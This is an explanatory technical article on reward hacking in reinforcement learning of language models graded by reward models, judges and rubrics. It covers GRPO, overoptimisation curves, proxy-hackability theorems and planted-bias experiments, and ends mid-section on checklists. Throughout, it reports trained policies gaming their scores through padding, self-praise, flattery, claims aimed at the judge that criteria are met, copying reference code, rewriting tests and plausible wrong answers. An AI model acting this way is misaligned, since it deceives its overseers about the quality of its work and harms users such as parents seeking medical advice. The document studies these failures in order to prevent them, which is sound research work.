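# Preventing reward hacking when evaluating open-ended language model tasks

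## Open-ended tasks, scored rewards and reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model in training learns to raise its score in ways that do not improve, and may reduce, the quality the score is meant to measure. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a language model, called the policy, writes responses, an evaluator scores each response, and the training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the evaluator can be a program that checks the answer. No such program exists for essays, medical advice, stories or research summaries, so another language model assigns the scores, and its scoring mistakes affect what the policy learns.

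### Tasks with and without an answer key

For the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek required the final answer to each maths problem in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known result. It checked code with a compiler and a set of test cases. Checks like these have gaps, since a lucky guess with faulty working gets the same reward as a sound derivation, but confident prose cannot make the comparison rule accept a wrong answer.

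An open-ended task is one where neither a program nor a single correct answer can settle whether a response is good. Suppose a parent types that their baby has a fever. A good reply has to get the facts right, put any urgent advice where the parent will see it, and leave out what would bury it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, say such an answer needs factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning quality all at once. Two good replies might hardly share a sentence. A short story is even harder to judge, because careful readers can disagree about which of two drafts is better. Older automatic metrics counted the words that a response shared with a reference answer. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that these metrics tend to match human preferences poorly, because a good response can differ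 greatly from the reference.

Developers use three kinds of evaluator for such tasks. A reward model is a language model trained on comparisons between responses to give any new response a single number. DeepSeek trained one on 66,000 pairs in which an earlier DeepSeek model had picked the better response. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade. It takes in the question and the response and returns a score, often after writing out its reasons. Wolfe's list of judges' known weaknesses includes a bias toward longer responses, a bias toward the judge's own writing, and poor grading of questions that the judge could not answer itself.

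The newest method gives the judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, with labels ranging from "Essential" to "Pitfall". For the fever question, one criterion might be that the reply states plainly when to seek emergency care, and another that it asks the baby's age. The reward is roughly the share of the total weight that the response earns. People can read a rubric and argue about it, which they cannot do with the internals of a reward model, but a language model still decides whether each criterion is met.

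DeepSeek's choices show that developers trust these scores much less than automated checks by a program. The company did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks. In the last stage of R1's training, which ran for 1,700 steps, it used preference-based rewards only for the final 400, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

### One step of training

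Much of the research on rubric rewards trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The algorithm takes a prompt and samples a group of responses from the policy: 64 in the original work, 16 for R1, often 8 in rubric training. The evaluator scores each one. The algorithm then compares each score with the rest of its group, and the result is the response's advantage:

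$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the whole group. Suppose the policy writes four replies to the worried parent and the evaluator scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5. The average squared distance from the mean is 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3.

| Reply | Reward | Distance from mean | Advantage |
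|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.00 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| D | 1.0 | +0.5 | +1.67 |

The algorithm now adjusts the policy's parameters to make text like reply D more probable and text like the other three less probable, especially text like A. When the evaluator gives one score for the whole response, every token (a word or piece of a word) in it gets the same advantage. If D contains one sentence of sound advice and ten of filler, the update makes all eleven more probable.

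This calculation uses nothing about reply D except its score, so the advantage is +1.67 whether D was the best reply or contained something that misled the evaluator. Training then favours D over the three other replies, which may have been honest attempts. *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write low-level programs for graphics chips, reports a similar problem. When a small model could not write a working program, it copied the reference implementation it was supposed to improve on. The copies were probably the only samples in their groups with any reward, so the normalisation reinforced them disproportionately.

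Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how large the differences between rewards were. Rewards of 0.50, 0.52, 0.52 and 0.58 give the same four advantages as the rewards in the table. So if four replies are about equally good and the evaluator slightly favours the one with a compliment in it, the compliment is reinforced as strongly as a large difference in quality would be. When all the scores in a group are equal, every response is at the mean, so the scores provide no signal for updating the policy. For example, in one run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight responses had full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups at the 600-step checkpoint.

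GRPO usually also includes a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model, normally the model that training started from, to discourage the policy from moving far from it. To estimate the divergence, developers sample responses from the current policy and average the logarithm of how much more probable each response is under the policy than under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical. It measures how far the policy has moved, whether the policy has learned better medicine or learned to ramble. Developers differ widely in how heavily they weight the penalty. DeepSeek used a weight of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1, while the main experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training in medicine and other fields, omitted the penalty.

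### What counts as reward hacking

Training increases the proxy reward, a score that stands in for true quality. True quality is what the developers want from a response, and it cannot be measured directly. Researchers estimate it with a gold judge, a stronger judge or panel of judges that plays no part in training, and compare its verdicts with those of the training judge, whose scores the policy learns from. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three frontier models from different companies. Compared with human experts in medicine and science, the panel's members scored 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure out of 100 that weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally. Human graders agree with one another about as well, but this is still well short of certainty, so the researchers treat the panel as "a stronger reference, not ground truth".

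Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward in ways that leave true quality unchanged or lower it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a policy that, after training on a rubric reward, answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case. One criterion was that the advice to see a doctor not be lost in a wall of text.

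Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across all policies that choose their actions with some randomness, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant (leaving aside the trivial case in which both rank every policy alike). The theorem therefore rules out a useful but imperfect score that no policy could exploit, though it does not show whether a given training run will find a policy that exploits the score.

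Overoptimisation, a related term, means training past the point where quality starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. The term goes back to 2023 work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises their finding that, beyond a certain point, further training against a learned reward model lowers the reward from a gold reward model.

A judge that makes mistakes is not yet a case of reward hacking. Every judge has some false-positive rate, the share of bad responses or unmet criteria that it accepts, and it has one before training begins. What matters is whether training feeds on the mistakes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the distinction by splitting the judge's score $J$ into three parts:

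$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

The first term is true quality, $B$ is the judge's systematic bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. Noise can raise a weak reply's score in one group and lower a good reply's score in the next, so its effects largely cancel over many groups, though it slows learning. Bias shifts scores the same way every time, so its effects accumulate. On this account, reward hacking occurs when the average of $B$ rises during training while average true quality stays flat or falls.

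A policy does not always learn to exploit a consistent bias in its reward. The same researchers built a test environment, CHERRL, in which they planted a known bias by adding a bonus to the score whenever a response showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They tried four biases on each of two datasets. In six of the eight settings, the policy adopted the feature and the biased score rose above the clean one. The policy did not adopt blessing phrases on an instruction-following dataset or a particular layout on medical questions. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare in the policy's ordinary output for training to find them. This fits GRPO, which can reinforce only what the policy has already sampled, but a longer run might have found both.

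The term "reward hacking" also covers tampering, which is a different problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts exploits by what they act on. Some inflate surface features such as length, some fake the reasoning behind an answer, some play on the evaluator's blind spots, and, at the far end, some exploit the environment itself, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests it has to pass. A model that only writes a story or a medical reply has no tests to rewrite. When it hacks its reward, the evaluator runs as the developers built it but returns a score that is too high. Exploits in code are also often easier to ban, because developers can list forbidden operators, which they can't do for an essay. *Kevin*, for example, gave zero reward to any response that used the ready-made operators of PyTorch, a standard programming library.

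### Common forms in open-ended work

A handful of exploits account for much of what researchers report:

- Padding: the response grows without gaining content, like the 2,500-word stories in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) that carry on through one epilogue after another.
- Self-praise: the response commends its own quality, a habit that a policy picked up in early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025).
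- Flattery: the response wins marks with a warm or admiring tone, which the CHERRL paper by Wang and colleagues counts among the failures of earlier rubric-based systems.
- Templates: the response follows one layout whatever the question; *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of a tidy bulleted opening that passes for good organisation regardless of what comes after it.
- Text aimed at the judge: the response asserts that it meets the criteria, as happened more and more in *OPD Before RL*, even where the derivation or explanation that the prompt had asked for was missing.
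- Narrowing to one theme: the policy keeps returning to a motif that the reward happens to favour.

The forms overlap, and some exploits fit none of them neatly. For example, the story-writing runs that the first item is based on also produced dialogue that seems deep, but in which characters trade dramatic lines that contradict each other or mean nothing.

Narrowing is the hardest of the six to notice, and it has reached a widely used product. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to score responses with goblins or gremlins above responses to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two thirds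 of its mentions of goblins, but the metaphors also increased, at nearly the same relative rate, in training samples where the setting was off. This hack is mild, and OpenAI grants that a single goblin could be charming. The problem is the repetition, which a judge that grades one response at a time cannot detect.

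## Why a score stops tracking quality under training

Training reinforces the responses that score highest, and some of those score highest because the judge overrates them. A judge can therefore mislead training even if its scores are right on average.

### How selection picks out errors

Best-of-n sampling shows the effect without any training. A model writes n responses to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the developer keeps the top scorer. The judge's score is again true quality plus bias plus noise, and for now bias and noise can count together as the judge's error. Suppose four replies to the parent of the feverish baby turn out like this:

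| Reply | True quality | Judge's error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| F | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| G | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.8 |
| H | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The errors cancel out across the four replies, so the judge's ratings are correct on average. But the winner is G, the reply with the largest error, and two of the three losers are better. Another draw might have gone well, but over many draws the winner's error will be above average, because a large positive error helps a reply win.

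Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the effect for a simple case. Let quality $X$ and error $Z$ be independent and normally distributed, with errors that average zero. The expected quality of a response with score $s$ is then

$$E[X \mid s] = \mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average quality. If quality and error vary equally, half of any lead in the score is quality and half is error. The best of 4 responses then scores 1.46 above the mean on average, in standard deviations of quality, and 0.73 of that is error. The best of 100 scores 3.55 above the mean, and 1.77 of that is error. The judge is no worse than before, but harder selection has found larger mistakes.

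Quality also rises in this model and never falls. Independent, normally distributed error can inflate the score, but it can't make the chosen responses worse. For quality to fall, there must be something else, such as a link between the error and what the policy is changing. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. It may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Mild selection for length then improves the answers, but strong selection produces answers far longer than any in the data, where the pattern no longer holds.

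Reinforcement learning reaches such regions more easily than best-of-n. Best-of-n can only return something the starting model wrote, while training repeats the selection thousands of times, each time from a policy that the previous round has shifted. A fixed reward model also gives the same response the same score every time, so a policy can repeatedly exploit even the errors that look like noise across a test set.

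### The rise and fall of quality

By 2022 researchers had often seen quality fall while a reward model's score rose, but measuring the effect carefully would have taken too many human comparisons. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised policies from the GPT-3 series against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

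One riddle from the experiment asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", which is correct. The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was a pothole. The gold model also wrongly scored the pothole above the sponge, at 0.55 versus 0.48.

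Single questions jump around like this, but the average gold score over many questions followed smooth curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in gold score over the starting policy was then close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The coefficient $a$ governs the early rise and $b$ the later fall. Their values differ between methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. The researchers chose the formula for the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000. The RL curve cannot be right at the start of training, where its slope is infinite. The researchers fitted both curves to measurements rather than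 deriving them from theory.

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the RL curve has slope $0.6 - 0.4\ln d$. The gain therefore peaks at $\ln d = 1.5$, where $d \approx 4.5$ and the KL divergence is about 20. It falls back to zero at $\ln d = 2.5$, where the divergence is about 148.

| KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
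| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

Beyond a divergence of 148, the policy is worse than the model it started from. Under this formula, quality returns to its starting level at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. Divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no KL penalty, so the return would come after about 2.7 times as many steps as the peak. A developer who trains past the peak has some time before the policy becomes worse than the starting model, but can't detect the decline from the proxy reward, which keeps rising throughout.

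Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their gold scores declined more gently. More preference data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold once policies could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

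The models are now old, but the same rise and fall has appeared with newer evaluators. In a medical run in *Rubric Dropout*, the training score and the gold score rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The training score kept rising, to 72%, but by step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240. In the corresponding science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

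Scores can also stop tracking quality in creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of a judge that compares two stories at a time. Under one trained judge, which reasoned before each verdict, the policy's gold rating, an Elo score calculated from wins and losses, peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. The gold evaluator was a model trained to predict Reddit votes on human-written stories. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, so some of the fall may reflect its errors on stories unlike its training data.

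### How much selection the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the developer allows a KL divergence of $K$, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

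Their derivation treats optimisation as choosing from a pool of responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that stays within $K$ of a base policy chosen without regard to the rewards can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data set a second limit, and the lower of the two applies. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and don't help the policy choose among the rest, so the policy can do no better than the best response the data cover. The best of $2M$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$ above the average, and the limit is lower still if few of those responses suit the prompt.

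The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one gives the policy room to exploit the reward model's errors. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, only doubles the budget and raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

To test the formula, the researchers trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on preference labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 candidate responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks. Growth in proportion to $M$ explained 57%, which rules it out, but plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The square root's advantage was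 clearer for the larger proxies. The experiments establish that returns to data diminish steeply, but the exact formula is less certain.

With the 2022 curves, a developer had to fit $a$ and $b$ separately for each reward model. The new work instead makes the safe amount of optimisation depend on the data used to train the reward model. It does not replace the curves, because its theory limits the gain without deriving the fall that follows, and its experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of existing samples, with no reinforcement learning. The formula also does not apply directly to a judge prompted with a rubric, because it needs a number of comparisons and such a judge has none.

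### When a proxy cannot be hacked

The impossibility theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers policies that act with some randomness. Without randomness, an imperfect proxy can be safe, as their example of a cleaning robot shows. The robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, chosen from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe, because no set of rooms scores higher on the proxy than another while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

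The safe proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing otherwise scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1, so the proxy ranks the less valuable robot higher. Language models also act at random, because they sample their words. The rooms could stand for three criteria for an essay, one of which the rubric leaves out.

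The general theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It applies to any set of policies that contains some policy along with every slight adjustment of that policy's probabilities. It still applies when the set is limited to policies that score close to the maximum, because that smaller set also meets this condition.

For finite sets of policies, by contrast, some informative unhackable proxy always exists, provided the policies differ in more than one direction in how often they visit each state and take each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected an earlier version of this condition. A developer choosing among a dozen saved checkpoints has a finite set, but the theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, and the developer's rubric may not be one.

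Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict, arguably too strict, because a single pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order makes the proxy hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition, under which hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. On the worked curve above, a run that stops at a divergence of 100 has lost more than half its gain, but it does not count as hacking under this looser definition because it is still better than the base policy.

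### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty discourages a policy from moving far from its starting model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this limits the harm from such movement depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. They model the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially fast. If it is heavy-tailed, the probability falls more slowly, and enormous errors are rare but never negligible.

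Suppose that one response in a million gets a proxy reward of 1,000 or more by mistake, while typical rewards are near zero. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time raises its average reward by at least about 10. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.08, because the other 99% of its behaviour is unchanged. If the errors follow a power law, rewards of 10,000 might occur once in a hundred million responses. Producing those 0.1% of the time gives the same gain with a divergence of about 0.01. By the theorem, when error is heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the starting model.

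If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself is light-tailed and has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality rises without bound as the developer relaxes the penalty. These assumptions are demanding, and independence is the doubtful one. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, although the two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality were not independent. It isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality, without being independent of it. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, the judge makes errors only on middling responses, so the highest scores go almost entirely to middling responses.

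Later work has found that heavier tails do not always make the problem worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example where error and quality are linked so that quality falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, because its expected reward can grow no faster than a power of $\ln n$.

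For rubric rewards, the catastrophic case is mostly a theoretical worry. A score that is a share of the available weight cannot exceed 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. The theorem also shows only that the bad policies exist, and a GRPO run that samples eight responses at a time would rarely produce a one-in-a-million response to reinforce. A bounded score can still stop tracking quality if it has a bias that common responses trigger.

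### Planting a known bias

In real training, nobody observes bias separately from quality. CHERRL, the environment in which Wang and colleagues planted known biases, measures the two separately with two judges. One judge produces a clean score by grading each response against the rubric. The other checks only for the planted feature and returns 1 or 0. The policy trains on the clean score, plus 0.5 whenever the feature is present. Both judges were versions of Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy was the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

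The researchers date the onset of hacking to the first step at which two measures both pass a threshold. One is the average gap between the training score and the clean score, and the other is the share of top-scoring responses that show the feature. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and used the most common onset step, with the earliest and latest as a range. They also use these onsets to grade a detection agent.

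In the six of eight settings where the policy took up the planted feature, onset came anywhere from step 68 to step 478:

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset step (range) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 27.3 |
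| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 36.1 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 44.4 |
| Medical | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 43.2 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses. Within each task, biases with higher ratios had earlier onsets. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature that tends to accompany good responses is reinforced along with them, until it is common enough for the bonus to take over reinforcing it. Three biases per task is weak evidence for a general rule, and the ratio for the layout bias rises from 0.86 to 1.01 when only the first 30 steps are counted. A bias can also take hold without this association, since the policy learned self-praise even though it was more common in poor responses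 on both tasks.

Hacking began earlier when the bonus was larger. For certain words on medical questions, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0. How quickly it then spread depended on how easily the policy could produce the rewarded feature. When prompted directly for the layout, the small model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. In training, the share of responses with the layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, regardless of the bonus.

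Reward hacking kept the policy from learning much of what it should have. Training on the clean score alone raised the instruction-following benchmark from 31.7 to 33.3, while the three hacked runs ended 6 to 10 points below 33.3, worse than the untrained model. On the medical benchmark, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The other two medical biases left the policy slightly better than it started, but with less than half the improvement from clean training. Self-praise was the last bias to appear on each task and the most damaging, so a bias that appears earlier is not necessarily more harmful.

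Some of the damage did not show up on an outside benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that a language model grades, the self-praising instruction-following model scored 10.5 and the cleanly trained one scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's grader also rewards the same habits.

### From planted biases to natural ones

Because CHERRL plants a bias, it can compare training with and without that bias, which observing ordinary runs does not allow. The comparison is strong evidence that a consistent bonus for an irrelevant feature can dominate a run and lower quality. Six of the eight settings were hacked, but that isn't an estimate of how often this happens with real judges, because the researchers chose the biases and set the bonus at half of the clean score's full range. Real biases are often smaller, vary by degree and come mixed together.

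The clean judge has natural biases, which the experiment counts as quality. Two of the researchers checked its scores by hand at 24 points in training, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is close enough to study a planted bonus of 0.5, but not close enough to rule out a natural bias of a few hundredths.

The clearest evidence on natural errors comes from tasks with known answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school maths problems without planting any bias. The judges saw each problem and solution but no answer key, as a judge of open-ended work would. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, while the judges accepted more answers in all 11 pairings with a record of acceptance. With one 3-billion-parameter judge,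 acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% as their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The strongest judge, with 7 billion parameters, accepted 16% of that policy's wrong answers before training and 47% late in training. The judge had not changed, but the policy had moved towards the kinds of wrong answer that the judge accepts.

Those answers were fluent solutions with a mistake somewhere, and they had no telltale phrase or layout. One correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added them up to 31 instead of 41. In CHERRL, researchers can count a planted feature because they know what to look for. Here only the answer key exposed the errors, and essays and medical replies don't have answer keys.

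## Choosing the kind of score

Different kinds of score have different errors that training can exploit. Developers choose mainly among four kinds: the output of a reward model trained on preferences, a judge's grade for a single response, a pairwise comparison of responses, and the share of rubric criteria that a response meets. They can combine any of these with programmatic checks.

### The four formulas

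Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. As *CDRRM* (2026) sets it out, the probability that people prefer response $y_c$ to response $y_r$ for a prompt $x$ is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Most of the work comes before scoring starts. For example, *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 200,000 labelled pairs to train a reward model for creative writing. Scoring then takes little compute, because the model returns a number without writing out any reasoning. The usual exploit is to exaggerate features that accompanied the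 preferred responses in the data, such as length or tidy formatting.

A judge that gives an absolute score needs only a prompt, not preference data. In the simplest version, used as a baseline in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the judge grades each response from 1 to 10, and the reward is that grade rescaled to between 0 and 1. This takes one call per response, but the grades are coarse. With only ten grades, a group of 16 responses always contains ties. The judge may also miss large differences between responses. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun et al., 2025) gives the example of a judge that awarded 100 points both to a correct Spanish translation and to a jumble of fragments in several languages. A model trained on this kind of score typically exploits it by writing responses that look right at a glance.

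A pairwise judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In a group of $G$ responses, the reward can be the share of comparisons that a response wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,]$$

Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 judge calls. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a judge that scored each response separately. Judges also tend to favour the response in one position. *Open Rubric System* (2026) therefore runs each comparison in both orders and records a tie when the verdicts conflict, which doubles the number of calls.

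Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, argue that comparisons suit creative writing because a grade such as 8 out of 10 has no fixed meaning, and because comparisons remove differences in difficulty between prompts. GRPO already removes those differences by subtracting the group's mean. Comparison lets the judge distinguish more finely between two texts by seeing them side by side, but it doesn't remove a bias towards the longer text or the one with more compliments. The average win rate in a group is also always one half, so the training reward can't show whether the policy is improving.

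Written out in full, the rubric reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. *Rubrics as Rewards* gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. It phrases pitfalls positively, so a response earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. Suppose the rubric for the feverish baby has one criterion of each kind: say when to seek emergency care (essential), ask the baby's age (important), explain how to take a temperature (optional), and avoid recommending adult medicine (pitfall). A reply that meets only the first and last criteria scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. A reply with no advice still scores 0.9/2.9, or 0.31, because it doesn't recommend adult medicine.

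Rubrics in the medical dataset of *Rubrics as Rewards* have 7.5 criteria on average, so grading 16 responses one criterion at a time takes about 120 calls, as many as comparing every pair of responses. Policies typically exploit rubrics by satisfying the wording of the criteria and neglecting everything else. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, some policies wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. Policies can also exploit flaws in the criteria, such as the overlap that *CDRRM* finds in many generated rubrics.

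### Rubrics against single scores

*Rubrics as Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO on two separate sets of about 20,000 prompts, one medical and one science. Compared with training on a judge's single score, the best rubric method gave relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

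A smaller experiment shows more clearly where the improvement came from. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Single score | 23.9% |
| Single score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Generated rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
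| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The rubric added 8.1 points when neither method used a reference answer and 4.2 when both did. Giving the single-score judge a reference answer added 7.8 points without any rubric. Much of a rubric's benefit can therefore come from telling the judge what a good answer contains, which a reference answer also partly does.

HealthBench scores may also overstate the benefit of the rubric methods, because HealthBench itself grades with rubrics. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so a gain there is better evidence that the policy learned more than how to satisfy rubrics, but that gain was much smaller. The training runs lasted only 300 steps, so the comparison shows little about which reward would stay more reliable in long training.

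The method that did best in these experiments had the judge read the whole rubric and give one grade from 1 to 10, instead of using a weighted sum. The researchers didn't have to choose weights, but they had no record of which criteria a response had failed. Removing the pitfalls from the rubrics made no difference (37.2% either way). The researchers suspect that the generated pitfalls were too vague to catch the policy's real mistakes.

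The rubric's benefit also depended on the judge. It raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, but made almost no difference with a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family (24.9% and 25.0%). Results across four judges were too irregular to establish how the benefit changes with judge size, although it was largest with the weakest judge.

### Checklists against reward models

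Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists with two highly rated reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. They generated checklists for 130,000 real user instructions and sampled two responses to each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter judge model scored each response on each checklist item from 0 to 100, and a program also checked items that could be verified exactly, such as the presence of a keyword. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring response, using direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than GRPO.

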